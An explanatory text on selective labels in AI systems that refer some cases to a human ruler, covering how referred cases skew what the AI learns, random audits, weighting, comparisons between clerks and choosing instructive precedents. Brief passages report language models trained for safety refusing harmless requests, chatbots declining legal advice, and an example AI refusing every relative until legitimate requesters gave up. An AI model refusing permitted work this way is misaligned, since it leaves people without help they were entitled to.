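In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found a much more worrying pattern among heart patients. They trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery after catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. All the patients in the training data had come to an emergency department and undergone this test.

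The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Patients who had no heart test had no test result to use as the outcome, so the researchers checked whether they suffered a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within 30 days. On this measure, the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing.

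Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to heart disease that does not show on an ECG. Doctors usually send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only when something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with a normal ECG therefore have hidden disease unusually often, and a model can learn to treat a normal ECG as a bad sign. The same thing happened with the plain letters, where the support staff had heard the callers and the AI had not.

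In a simulation, the reversal appeared only when testing was selective and some of the disease was invisible on the ECG. With strong selection and 70% of the disease invisible, a model trained on tested patients scored 0.378 on untested ones. Adjusting for selection using the ECG alone did not change the score, but adding the extra information that doctors had acted on raised it to 0.638.

The simulation is better evidence for this explanation than the real patients, because the real comparison changes the outcome as well as the patients. This matters in another part of the study, where the researchers trained a model on patients in Chongqing, China, to recognise unstable angina, a condition that often leaves the ECG normal, and applied it to the untested patients. The model ranked them almost backwards, with major events in 34.3% of the lowest-scoring tenth and 5.7% of the highest-scoring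 tenth. But it also scored only 0.402 for the same events among catheterised patients, so the move to untested patients cannot explain the whole reversal. Part of it may have arisen because unstable angina, by definition, involves no detectable damage to the heart muscle, whereas many of the events did.

### When biased selection helps the people it targets

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that an AI trained on data from biased decisions can reverse the bias, although people often assume the AI will copy it.

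The main example is police searches for contraband, such as drugs or weapons. Suppose two groups each contain 200 people whose recorded details are identical. In each group, 100 people act nervously, and 40% of them carry contraband. The other 100 are calm, and 10% of them carry it. Officers see who is nervous but don't record it. They search only the nervous people in the group they trust, but everybody in the group they distrust.

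| What a model learns to predict | Trusted group | Distrusted group |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people whom officers searched | 40% | 25% |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting everyone unsearched as carrying none | 20% | 25% |

A model trained on the searches rates the trusted group as riskier, although 25% of each group carries contraband. The more biased the officers are, the more people in the distrusted group they search on weak grounds, and the safer that group looks. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It also occurs in hiring. If managers demand more of Black applicants, those they hire will tend to perform better, and a model trained on employees' performance will favour Black applicants.

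The other two rows show the familiar result that the model inherits the bias. This happens if the model learns to predict the officers' decisions, or if the researcher assumes that people the officers didn't search had nothing to find. Rambachan and Roth found all three patterns in a simulation based on New York City police records from 2008 to 2013. They varied the officers' bias by hiding the results of some searches.

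Bias reversal requires officers to act on information the model lacks, and to be biased in whom they search, not in what they report finding. If the model cannot use a person's race, the effect can go either way. Reviewers therefore can't count on two biases cancelling out. The result does show that they can't infer the direction of the harm just from whom the selectors distrusted.

### When the ruling is the label

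The AI in a referral system has to predict what a human ruler would decide. This differs from predicting whether a pedestrian carries a weapon or a patient's artery is blocked, which are facts that don't depend on anyone's decision to look. *Judging facts, judging norms* similarly distinguishes predicting facts from predicting how people would judge them, and notes that courts already use predictions of reoffending, a matter of fact, to help decide bail.

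Because of this difference, the two kinds of bias can come from different people. Suppose the support staff distrust relatives who live abroad and forward all their requests, but forward a local relative's request only if the caller sounded evasive. A fair manager would approve most requests from abroad and refuse most of the local ones, so the AI would come to favour relatives abroad. But if the manager distrusts relatives abroad, the AI will learn that bias from her rulings. When both biases are present, the result depends on which is stronger.

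A company may also count every decision that nobody challenged as one the manager would have approved. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes the same shortcut in medicine, where researchers often record untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) use a more careful version of the idea in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They have a model learn from experts' decisions where the experts seem to agree consistently, but warn that experts may also share a mistake. The danger is greater if the consistent decisions are the AI's own, because sending out 500 door logs in the same way shows only that the AI is consistent.

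A missing ruling is much easier to recover than a missing outcome, though. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates labels that exist but are hidden from labels that come to exist only if a decision-maker accepts the person. A jailed defendant's behaviour on release is of the second kind, and no later inquiry can reveal it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in medicine, where nobody can observe whether treated patients would have recovered without treatment. It uses experts' guesses instead. By contrast, the manager's ruling is itself the label, so asking her to rule on a sedated tenant's log supplies the missing one, even if she had no opinion about the log before seeing the file.

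Her answer could still depend on when and how she is asked. She may be more relaxed about a log that went out last month than about one still waiting for her approval, and another manager might disagree with her. A reviewer should therefore have two managers decide some of the cases without seeing each other's answers. If managers disagree with each other in 10% of cases, a 10% disagreement between the managers and the AI is no sign of skew.

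### Looking for kinds of case with no rulings

The easiest check requires no new rulings. A reviewer groups requests by the features that seem to matter and counts the rulings in each group. For 1,000 requests from relatives, the result might look like this:

| Kind of request | Requests | Rulings | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant at home, 20 days or less | 210 | 6 | 5 |
| Tenant at home, more than 20 days | 90 | 30 | 29 |
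| Tenant out of reach, 20 days or less | 500 | 0 | – |
| Tenant out of reach, more than 20 days | 200 | 4 | 0 |

The manager has refused 34 of the 40 requests she has seen, but half of all requests are of a kind she has never ruled on. It is probably safe to infer how she would rule on these. She released long logs all four times when the tenant was out of reach, so she would presumably release short ones. Inference would be riskier if she had seen only requests for short logs, because approving those would not imply approving long ones.

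Not every gap deserves attention, because ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 kinds of request, most of which may never arise. A reviewer should start with the gaps where the AI acts most often or could do the most harm. The table also won't show a gap in a feature that nobody recorded. If the company does not record whether tenants can be consulted, the table has only two rows, and it shows no gap because both contain rulings.

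This kind of gap can mislead language models. Models that developers train to refuse harmful requests often start refusing harmless ones with similar wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the misleading features from the harmful training examples and used them to write 248 harmless requests. Training on these gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than training on about 22,000 ordinary harmless requests. The models were small and fairly old, but the result suggests that a large number of rulings shouldn't reassure us if none of them permits a case that shares the misleading features of the refused ones.

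A reviewer can also apply the rule inferred from the docket to the cases that the AI never refers, and compare its answers with what the AI does. De-Arteaga and colleagues did something similar with the hotline in 2018. In the example at the start, an AI that pools its rulings expects humans to refuse half of the routine requests. If it has been confidently granting nearly all of them, either its practice or its inferred rule must be wrong.

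### Moving the referral threshold

If selection is harmless, the rule the AI learns for a given kind of case should stay about the same when it refers more cases or fewer. Suppose the company lowers the bar for referral, so the AI also refers 100 of the 900 routine requests, and humans refuse 1 of them. There are now 41 refusals in 180 rulings. An AI that pools its rulings would lower its estimate of the refusal rate from 50% to 23%, although neither the requests nor the human rulers have changed. An AI that records which requests were borderline would keep its 50% estimate for those and add a separate estimate of 1% for routine ones.

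A reviewer can run part of this test on old data by leaving out the rulings that a stricter threshold would have excluded and inferring the rule again. It is better to vary the threshold at random from one request to the next, so that its effect isn't confused with a change in who is asking. As in contraction, the reviewer can then use the cases referred under the looser threshold to see what the stricter one missed.

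If the rule changes by more than chance would produce, that is a clear warning, but an unchanged rule is weaker evidence that the referred cases aren't misleading the AI. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems that observe an outcome only when the model's own score reaches a threshold. In such a system, some cases may lie far beyond every threshold the reviewer tries. For example, if the AI estimates a 99.5% chance that the daughter's request would be approved, raising the upper limit for referral from 90% to 95% will not send that request to the manager.

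### Comparing referred cases with audited ones

Only human rulings on cases that the AI did not choose to refer can show whether the referred cases mislead it. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) identifies the basic problem as having to evaluate a new system with data that the existing one produced. A random audit adds the missing rulings by having humans rule on a random share of the cases the AI would have decided alone.

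Without an audit, the rulings on referred cases can be consistent with very different refusal rates across all cases. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which only a quarter of the cases have labels, and those labels are evenly split. With 1,000 requests, this would mean the manager saw 250 and refused 125. Her true refusal rate could then be anywhere from 12.5%, if she would have approved all the others, to 87.5%, if she would have refused them all. More rulings from the same source would not narrow this range.

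Mansouri narrows the range by assuming a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between labelled and unlabelled cases that look the same. If the odds of refusal can differ by at most a factor of two, the refusal rate among the 750 unseen requests must lie between a third and two-thirds, which puts the overall rate between 37.5% and 62.5%. But the limit has to come from outside the docket, and the method needs some labels for every kind of case, so it would not work for the routine requests in the opening example, which have no rulings.

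To audit that example, the manager could rule on the 20 borderline requests that the AI did not refer. If she refuses about 10, the referred cases were typical of borderline requests. If she refuses only 2, something the AI did not record probably influenced which cases it sent. With so few cases, a gap in refusal rates of less than about 25 percentage points could easily be chance.

She could also rule on some routine requests. If she approved all ten in a sample, that would be enough to discredit the pooled estimate, because the chance of this would be less than 1 in 1,000 if humans refused half of such requests. Rare mistakes are much harder to find. About a third of the time, a random sample of 100 routine requests would include none of the 9 that she would refuse. An audit that finds no mistakes is therefore good evidence that the rule is not badly wrong, but weak evidence that the AI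 makes no serious mistakes.

Choosing audit cases by how much they could change the answer makes better use of her time. Mansouri hid known loan repayment outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Recovering the most informative outcomes first removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, compared with 16% for a random choice. This method ranks cases by the recorded features and the assumed limit on the odds, so it can miss a kind of case that the records do not distinguish. Some of the audit should therefore stay random.

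With the audited rulings, the reviewer can also measure skew directly by inferring one rule from the docket and another from an equally large random sample, applying both to the same new requests, and counting how often the results differ. A docket of 80 borderline requests contains 40 refusals, while a random sample of 80 from all 1,000 requests would contain about 5. An AI that pools its rulings would therefore infer very different rules from the two sets.

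Some disagreement is normal, because two random samples of that size would also lead to slightly different rules. The reviewer should also measure the disagreement between two such rules and count only the excess as skew. The manager can then rule on a sample of the requests where the original two rules disagree, to find out which is closer to her own view. She should not know which rule gave which answer, or whether the AI originally referred the request.

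## Correcting for the missing cases

Rulings from a random audit can show that the referred cases mislead the AI, and can also help correct its rule. The correction takes only arithmetic if the company knows how likely each case was to reach the manager. It takes more work when nobody knows those probabilities or when the people concerned have stopped asking.

### Audits and weights

In the example with 1,000 requests, the AI referred 80 of the 100 borderline requests and none of the 900 routine ones. The manager refused 40 of the 80, and she would have refused 59 of all 1,000. Suppose the company also sends her a random 10% of the routine requests. She would refuse 9 of the 900, so this adds 90 rulings, with 0.9 refusals among them on average.

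Pooling all these rulings would still put the refusal rate at 24% instead of 5.9%, because a borderline request had an 80% chance of reaching the manager and a routine one only a 10% chance. The remedy is to weight each ruling by one over its referral probability:

estimated refusals = Σ *Y*ᵢ / πᵢ

The sum covers every case with a ruling. *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the manager refused case *i* and 0 if she approved it, and πᵢ is the chance that the case would reach her. A borderline ruling therefore counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a routine one counts 10 times. The estimate is

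40 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 10 = 59,

which is the true number. Weighting works because a request with a one-in-ten chance of review counts ten times whenever it is included, so on average it counts once. An AI can use the same weights when it learns. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, describe the usual method, which divides the penalty for a wrong prediction on each labelled case by the probability that the case received a label.

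The audit more than doubles the manager's work, from 80 rulings to 170. The figure of 59 is based on 0.9 refusals per audit, which is an average over many audits. In about 39% of audits, the manager would find no refusals and estimate the total at 50. In another 39%, the manager would find one and estimate 60, and in the rest the estimate would be 70 or more.

A 1% audit would need only 9 rulings, but each would count 100 times. It would find nothing 91% of the time, and the rest of the time, the estimated total would be 150 or higher. Rateike and colleagues warn that weighting can make learning unstable in this way when the probabilities are small. Their method relies less on weights because it also learns from the recorded details of unlabelled cases. In their experiments, this gave steadier and fairer decisions than an earlier method that used only labelled cases. The housing company could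 similarly use the details of the 810 unaudited routine requests to learn which kinds of request exist and how common they are, though not how the manager would rule.

### Cases with no chance of referral

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that never reaches the manager, because there is no ruling to weight. Without the audit, the formula gives 50 refusals whether she would refuse 9 of the routine requests or 300.

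The choice of cases therefore has to be partly random. Rateike and colleagues give the example of a university that never learns how the applicants it rejects would have done. They cite an earlier finding by Kilbertus and colleagues that such a decision-maker must sometimes admit people at random, so that everyone has some chance of admission.

For a university, this means giving places to students it expects to fail. A referral system can experiment more easily, because the AI can act as it normally would and the manager can rule afterwards, or the AI can hold a randomly chosen request until she has ruled. Holding requests delays people whose requests were fine, but it is better for door logs, because the company cannot get them back after sending them.

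Weighting also fails if the company gets the referral probability wrong. In the earlier example about family disputes, support staff forwarded only 25 of 1,000 plain requests, mostly from callers who sounded evasive. The manager refused 20 of the 25, but she would have approved all the requests that staff held back. A reviewer who had only the letters would put the referral probability at 2.5% and count each ruling 40 times, which would give an estimate of 800 refusals when the true number is 20.

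A better method is to count those 25 rulings once each and audit a random sample of the other 975 requests. The manager would approve everything in the sample, so the estimate would be 20. The same method works for complaints. Nobody knows how likely a particular tenant was to complain, but the company knows which tenants did and can sample from the rest.

### Learning from several decision-makers

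A company may want to learn from old cases that it can no longer audit, perhaps because it has deleted the evidence. If several people chose which cases to send up, the company can learn something about the cases they held back by comparing their choices. The contraction method described earlier uses differences between such people to test a model, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses them to train one.

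Suppose the company assigns requests at random to two support clerks, Ana and Ben. Out of every 100 requests she receives, Ana forwards 70 to the manager, who refuses 23 of them. Ben forwards 30 out of every 100, and the manager refuses 11. The refusal rate among forwarded requests is 33% for Ana and 37% for Ben. But both clerks receive the same mix of requests on average, so Ana's 40 extra referrals account for the 12 extra refusals, a rate of 30%.

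Chen and colleagues give a general formula for cases whose recorded details are the same:

refusal rate = Cov(*DY*, *Z*) / Cov(*D*, *Z*).

Here *D* is 1 if a clerk forwarded the case, *Y* is 1 if the manager refused it, *Z* identifies the clerk, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two clerks, the formula reduces to 12 divided by 40.

The formula is valid only if the company assigns requests to clerks at random, the clerks forward different shares, and every request has some chance of reaching the manager. The choice of clerk must also affect only whether the manager sees a request, not how she rules. That last condition would fail if Ana's covering notes made people sound suspicious.

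Even then, the formula can be wrong if the clerks respond differently to something that nobody recorded. Suppose half of the callers sound evasive, and the manager would refuse 50% of their requests and 10% of the others, or 30% overall. Ana forwards 80% of the evasive callers' requests and 60% of the others, while Ben forwards 40% and 20%. Both clerks' forwarding rates are 20 percentage points higher for evasive callers, and the formula gives the correct 30%. If Ben instead forwarded 60% of the evasive callers' requests and none of the others, he would forward 30 of every 100 requests and the manager would refuse 15 of them. The formula would then give 8/40, or 20%. The true rate can't be that low, because the manager refused 23 of every 100 requests that went to Ana.

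Chen and colleagues think the assumption that rules this out is often too strong, so they also derive a range without it. Of every 100 requests that Ana received, the manager refused 23 and never saw 30, so the true refusal rate must lie between 23% and 53%. Ben's original figures give a range of 11% to 81%, which doesn't narrow Ana's range because it contains it. Ben would narrow the range if he forwarded many good requests that Ana tended to hold back.

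To test their methods, Chen and colleagues simulated ten loan officers deciding on 10,459 real home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. The officers' decisions determined which outcomes were available to the model, and depended partly on a factor hidden from it. Weighting by the recorded details did about as well as no correction at all. The method based on ranges did better, and its advantage grew as the hidden factor became more important. It also did better than the exact formula in tests designed to satisfy the formula's assumption, perhaps because the ratio of covariances is hard to estimate.

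A designer can randomise the AI's own referrals and record the probabilities. Comparing decision-makers is more useful for support staff and complaint desks, whose reasons are often missing from the files.

### Writing the missing cases

An audit covers only requests that people make. In an earlier example, the AI refused every relative, and 63 people with good reasons stopped asking. The company could write requests similar to theirs and show them to the manager to learn how she would have ruled.

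The case repositories proposed by Feng and colleagues are the most developed version of this idea. A repository collects questions that people might ask an AI and judgments about which answers are appropriate. The project uses legal advice as its example and has four steps.

The team collected 33 questions as seed cases from a Reddit forum for legal advice and from cases known to a practising attorney on the team. In one, the owner of a mobile game company who sells users' data and shows advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

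Legal experts discussed which facts would change what they considered a good answer. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play its games, and what data its advertisers collect.

The language model GPT-4 generated variants of the seed cases by changing one dimension at a time. In three variants of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or share it with the company.

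Members of the public rate five possible responses to each case on how appropriate each response is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit cases that are confusing or lack important details.

The published results come mainly from the experts. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops in which 20 experts produced 25 dimensions. (A poster by Feng and colleagues counts 28.) The experts agreed much less about what the AI should do. Most preferred that it give information without recommending an action, but some opposed any use of AI for legal questions. Those who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personal answers, so the choice of experts can affect the rulings.

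The project team promises results from a pilot with the public on its University of Washington website but does not give any there. The team also does not report whether a repository built this way improves an AI's decisions. Chen and Zhang measured gains from finding relevant precedents among decided past cases, so their results are only indirect evidence for using constructed cases.

The workshops do show that experts can identify facts a company would not think to record. In the University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, one participant describes somebody charged with drunk driving who is in the United States under DACA, a programme that gives some people who arrived as children protection from deportation. A conviction could lead to deportation, so a lawyer might recommend a completely different plea. The report on the workshops describes it as unrealistic to expect an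 AI to ask about DACA in every drunk-driving case. A company with only its own records might never learn that the question mattered.

### What the choice of seeds leaves out

Choosing seed cases introduces new selection effects. People who post on a legal forum already suspect they have a legal problem, whereas a tenant who does not know the landlord has broken the law has no reason to post. The attorney's cases may have come through the same filters that decide which disputes reach a lawyer or a court. The team then chose cases to cover a variety of aims, victims and kinds of damage, so the mix does not show how common each kind of case is.

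The experts narrowed the selection further. According to Cheong and colleagues, each workshop received 20 randomly chosen cases, and each expert picked two to four to examine. Cases that nobody picked probably contributed little to the list of dimensions.

Generating more variants does not solve this problem. Three variants of every seed on each of 28 dimensions would make 2,772 cases, but they would all come from the same 33 questions.

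At an event recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a doctor in the audience asked Feng whether the people selecting the cases might introduce their own biases. Feng agreed that selection needs careful procedures and suggested letting representative groups submit cases and vote on which to include. This would give more people a say, but voters may favour familiar problems, and few would think of a sedated tenant's door log. The company could instead draw its seeds at random from the AI's own log, including conversations in which people gave up, and ask experts which details to vary.

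Judgments in a repository can also become outdated. In 2023, the experts considered responses modelled on those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which tended to refuse to give detailed legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 chatbots released since 2023 and reports that developers have reconfigured popular models to refuse less often. Attorneys who reviewed some of the conversations found that chatbots failed to ask for relevant facts. Many of the experts in 2023 had wanted AI to ask follow-up questions, so identifying what matters does not ensure that an AI will ask about it.

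Constructed cases may be most useful for testing a draft rule. Feng gave the example of a rule that tells an AI to consider both sides of political issues. A question comparing four Canadian parties immediately shows that the rule needs rewriting. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the same research group later built for this kind of work. It lets people draft rules together and immediately see how a model behaves under them.

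### Choosing a case for what it teaches

Callander and Clark (2017) point out in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* that common-law courts usually refuse to rule on invented cases, partly because such cases lack context. In their model, a high court chooses among real cases but can hear only a few, and lower courts must decide the rest by comparing them with the high court's precedents.

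In the model, cases lie along a line according to their facts. Each case has a score, which is positive if the courts should permit the conduct and negative if they should not. A score far from zero means that the case is clear and that a mistake would be serious. Scores drift up and down along the line in a partly random way, so similar cases usually have similar scores but exceptions can occur anywhere. Only the high court can discover a score, by hearing the case. Between two precedents at points *l* and *r*, with scores *s*(*l*) and *s*(*r*), a lower court's best guess for a case at point *x* lies on the straight line joining them:

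*s*(*l*) + [(*x* − *l*) / (*r* − *l*)] × [*s*(*r*) − *s*(*l*)].

The manager corresponds to the high court, and the AI to the lower courts. Suppose she has approved a request for 20 days of door logs with a score of +1 and refused one for 80 days with a score of −3. The AI's estimated score crosses zero at 35 days, so a request of that length is the closest call. But the AI is least certain of the score at 50 days, halfway between the precedents.

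Callander and Clark prove that the most useful case lies strictly between these two points, unless they coincide. Near 35 days, the AI is likely to make mistakes, but probably small ones. Near 50 days, it knows least about the score but can be more confident that the answer is no. The best choice also depends on how a ruling would change the AI's decisions about similar requests, which together matter far more than the request itself.

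A request for 40 days might be a good choice. The AI expects the manager to refuse it, but how firmly she refuses matters. A score of −1 would move the AI's limit from 35 days to 30, while an approval with a score of +1 would move it to 50. To use her rulings this way, the AI needs to know both her decision and how close she found each case.

In the model, bolder choices are better when precedents exist on only one side. If the manager has approved 20 days and never refused anything, the most useful request to refer is one long enough that the AI expects her to refuse it. An AI that refers only requests just above its current limit, as in an earlier example, learns much more slowly.

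When a case falls between two that the manager has approved, her ruling usually changes nothing, because she approves it too. Occasionally she refuses, and the AI discovers an exception in an area where all its precedents were approvals.

### Referring to decide and referring to learn

The most instructive case often differs from the one in which the AI most needs help. Suppose the AI loses 3 points by asking the manager. It receives an unusual request, puts the chance of approval at 50%, and would lose 100 points by getting it wrong. It should ask, even if nobody ever makes such a request again, because it would lose 50 points on average by deciding alone.

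The AI is 80% sure that the manager would refuse a request for 40 days of logs, and a mistake would lose 10 points. Deciding alone loses only 2 points on average, so the AI has no reason to ask her if it considers only this request. But if 200 similar requests will follow, and her ruling would cut the AI's error rate on them from 20% to 5%, asking would save 300 points.

An AI should ask both to get the present case right, so that it doesn't mishandle the first request, and to learn, so that it doesn't miss the second opportunity. If the manager rules on the 40-day request to teach the AI, she should also make her ruling broad enough to apply to other cases.

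Callander and Clark's model is too simple to choose cases automatically. It assumes all the courts want the same thing, that one line can represent the facts, and that the high court can discover a case's exact score. A real manager may be inconsistent, and requests for door logs differ in more than length. The main lesson, that a case's value depends on what it reveals about other cases, does not require this precision.

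### Dividing the manager's time

Suppose the manager can make 170 rulings for every 1,000 requests. The table compares ways of dividing those rulings between borderline requests and a random audit of routine ones, assuming the AI gets half of the borderline requests she doesn't rule on wrong. The last column shows the standard error, or typical size of the error, when the company uses weighting to estimate how many of the 1,000 requests she would refuse.

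| Borderline requests ruled on | Routine requests audited | Borderline mistakes by the AI | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0 | 10.3 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 60 | 110 | 20 | 9.0 |
| 40 | 130 | 30 | 9.5 |

The estimate is about equally accurate in every row, but the number of mistakes varies greatly. The manager should therefore rule on all 100 borderline requests before she spends more time on the audit. This conclusion depends on the AI's ability to tell borderline requests from routine ones, which the audit tests. If she would refuse 300 of the routine requests instead of 9, an audit of 70 would find about 23 of them and expose the problem.

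She could then reduce the audit to 50 requests, which would raise the standard error to about 12, and use the other 20 rulings to teach the AI. She might rule on ten real requests whose answers would settle many others, and ten constructed requests of kinds that people no longer make. The company should record why each case reached her. When it estimates how often she would refuse, it should count each audited request 18 times, count each deliberately chosen real request once, and leave out the constructed ones.

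The best division will change. Each new precedent adds less as the record grows, so the manager can gradually make fewer rulings chosen to teach. The company should enlarge the audit after it installs a new model or changes its rules, because the AI may then be confident about different things.

The audit should continue even when no question seems worth the manager's time. In Callander and Clark's model, the high court eventually decides that no further case is worth hearing. Since it then learns nothing that could change its mind, it never hears another. But in practice, the cases can change. A colonial ordinance of 1647 allowed private ownership of beaches in what is now Maine, and courts more or less settled its meaning in the nineteenth century. Visiting the beach for leisure became common only in the twentieth, and by the 1980s people were back in court over whether the public could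 use the beaches. A random audit would give the manager a chance to notice a change like this before anybody complained.
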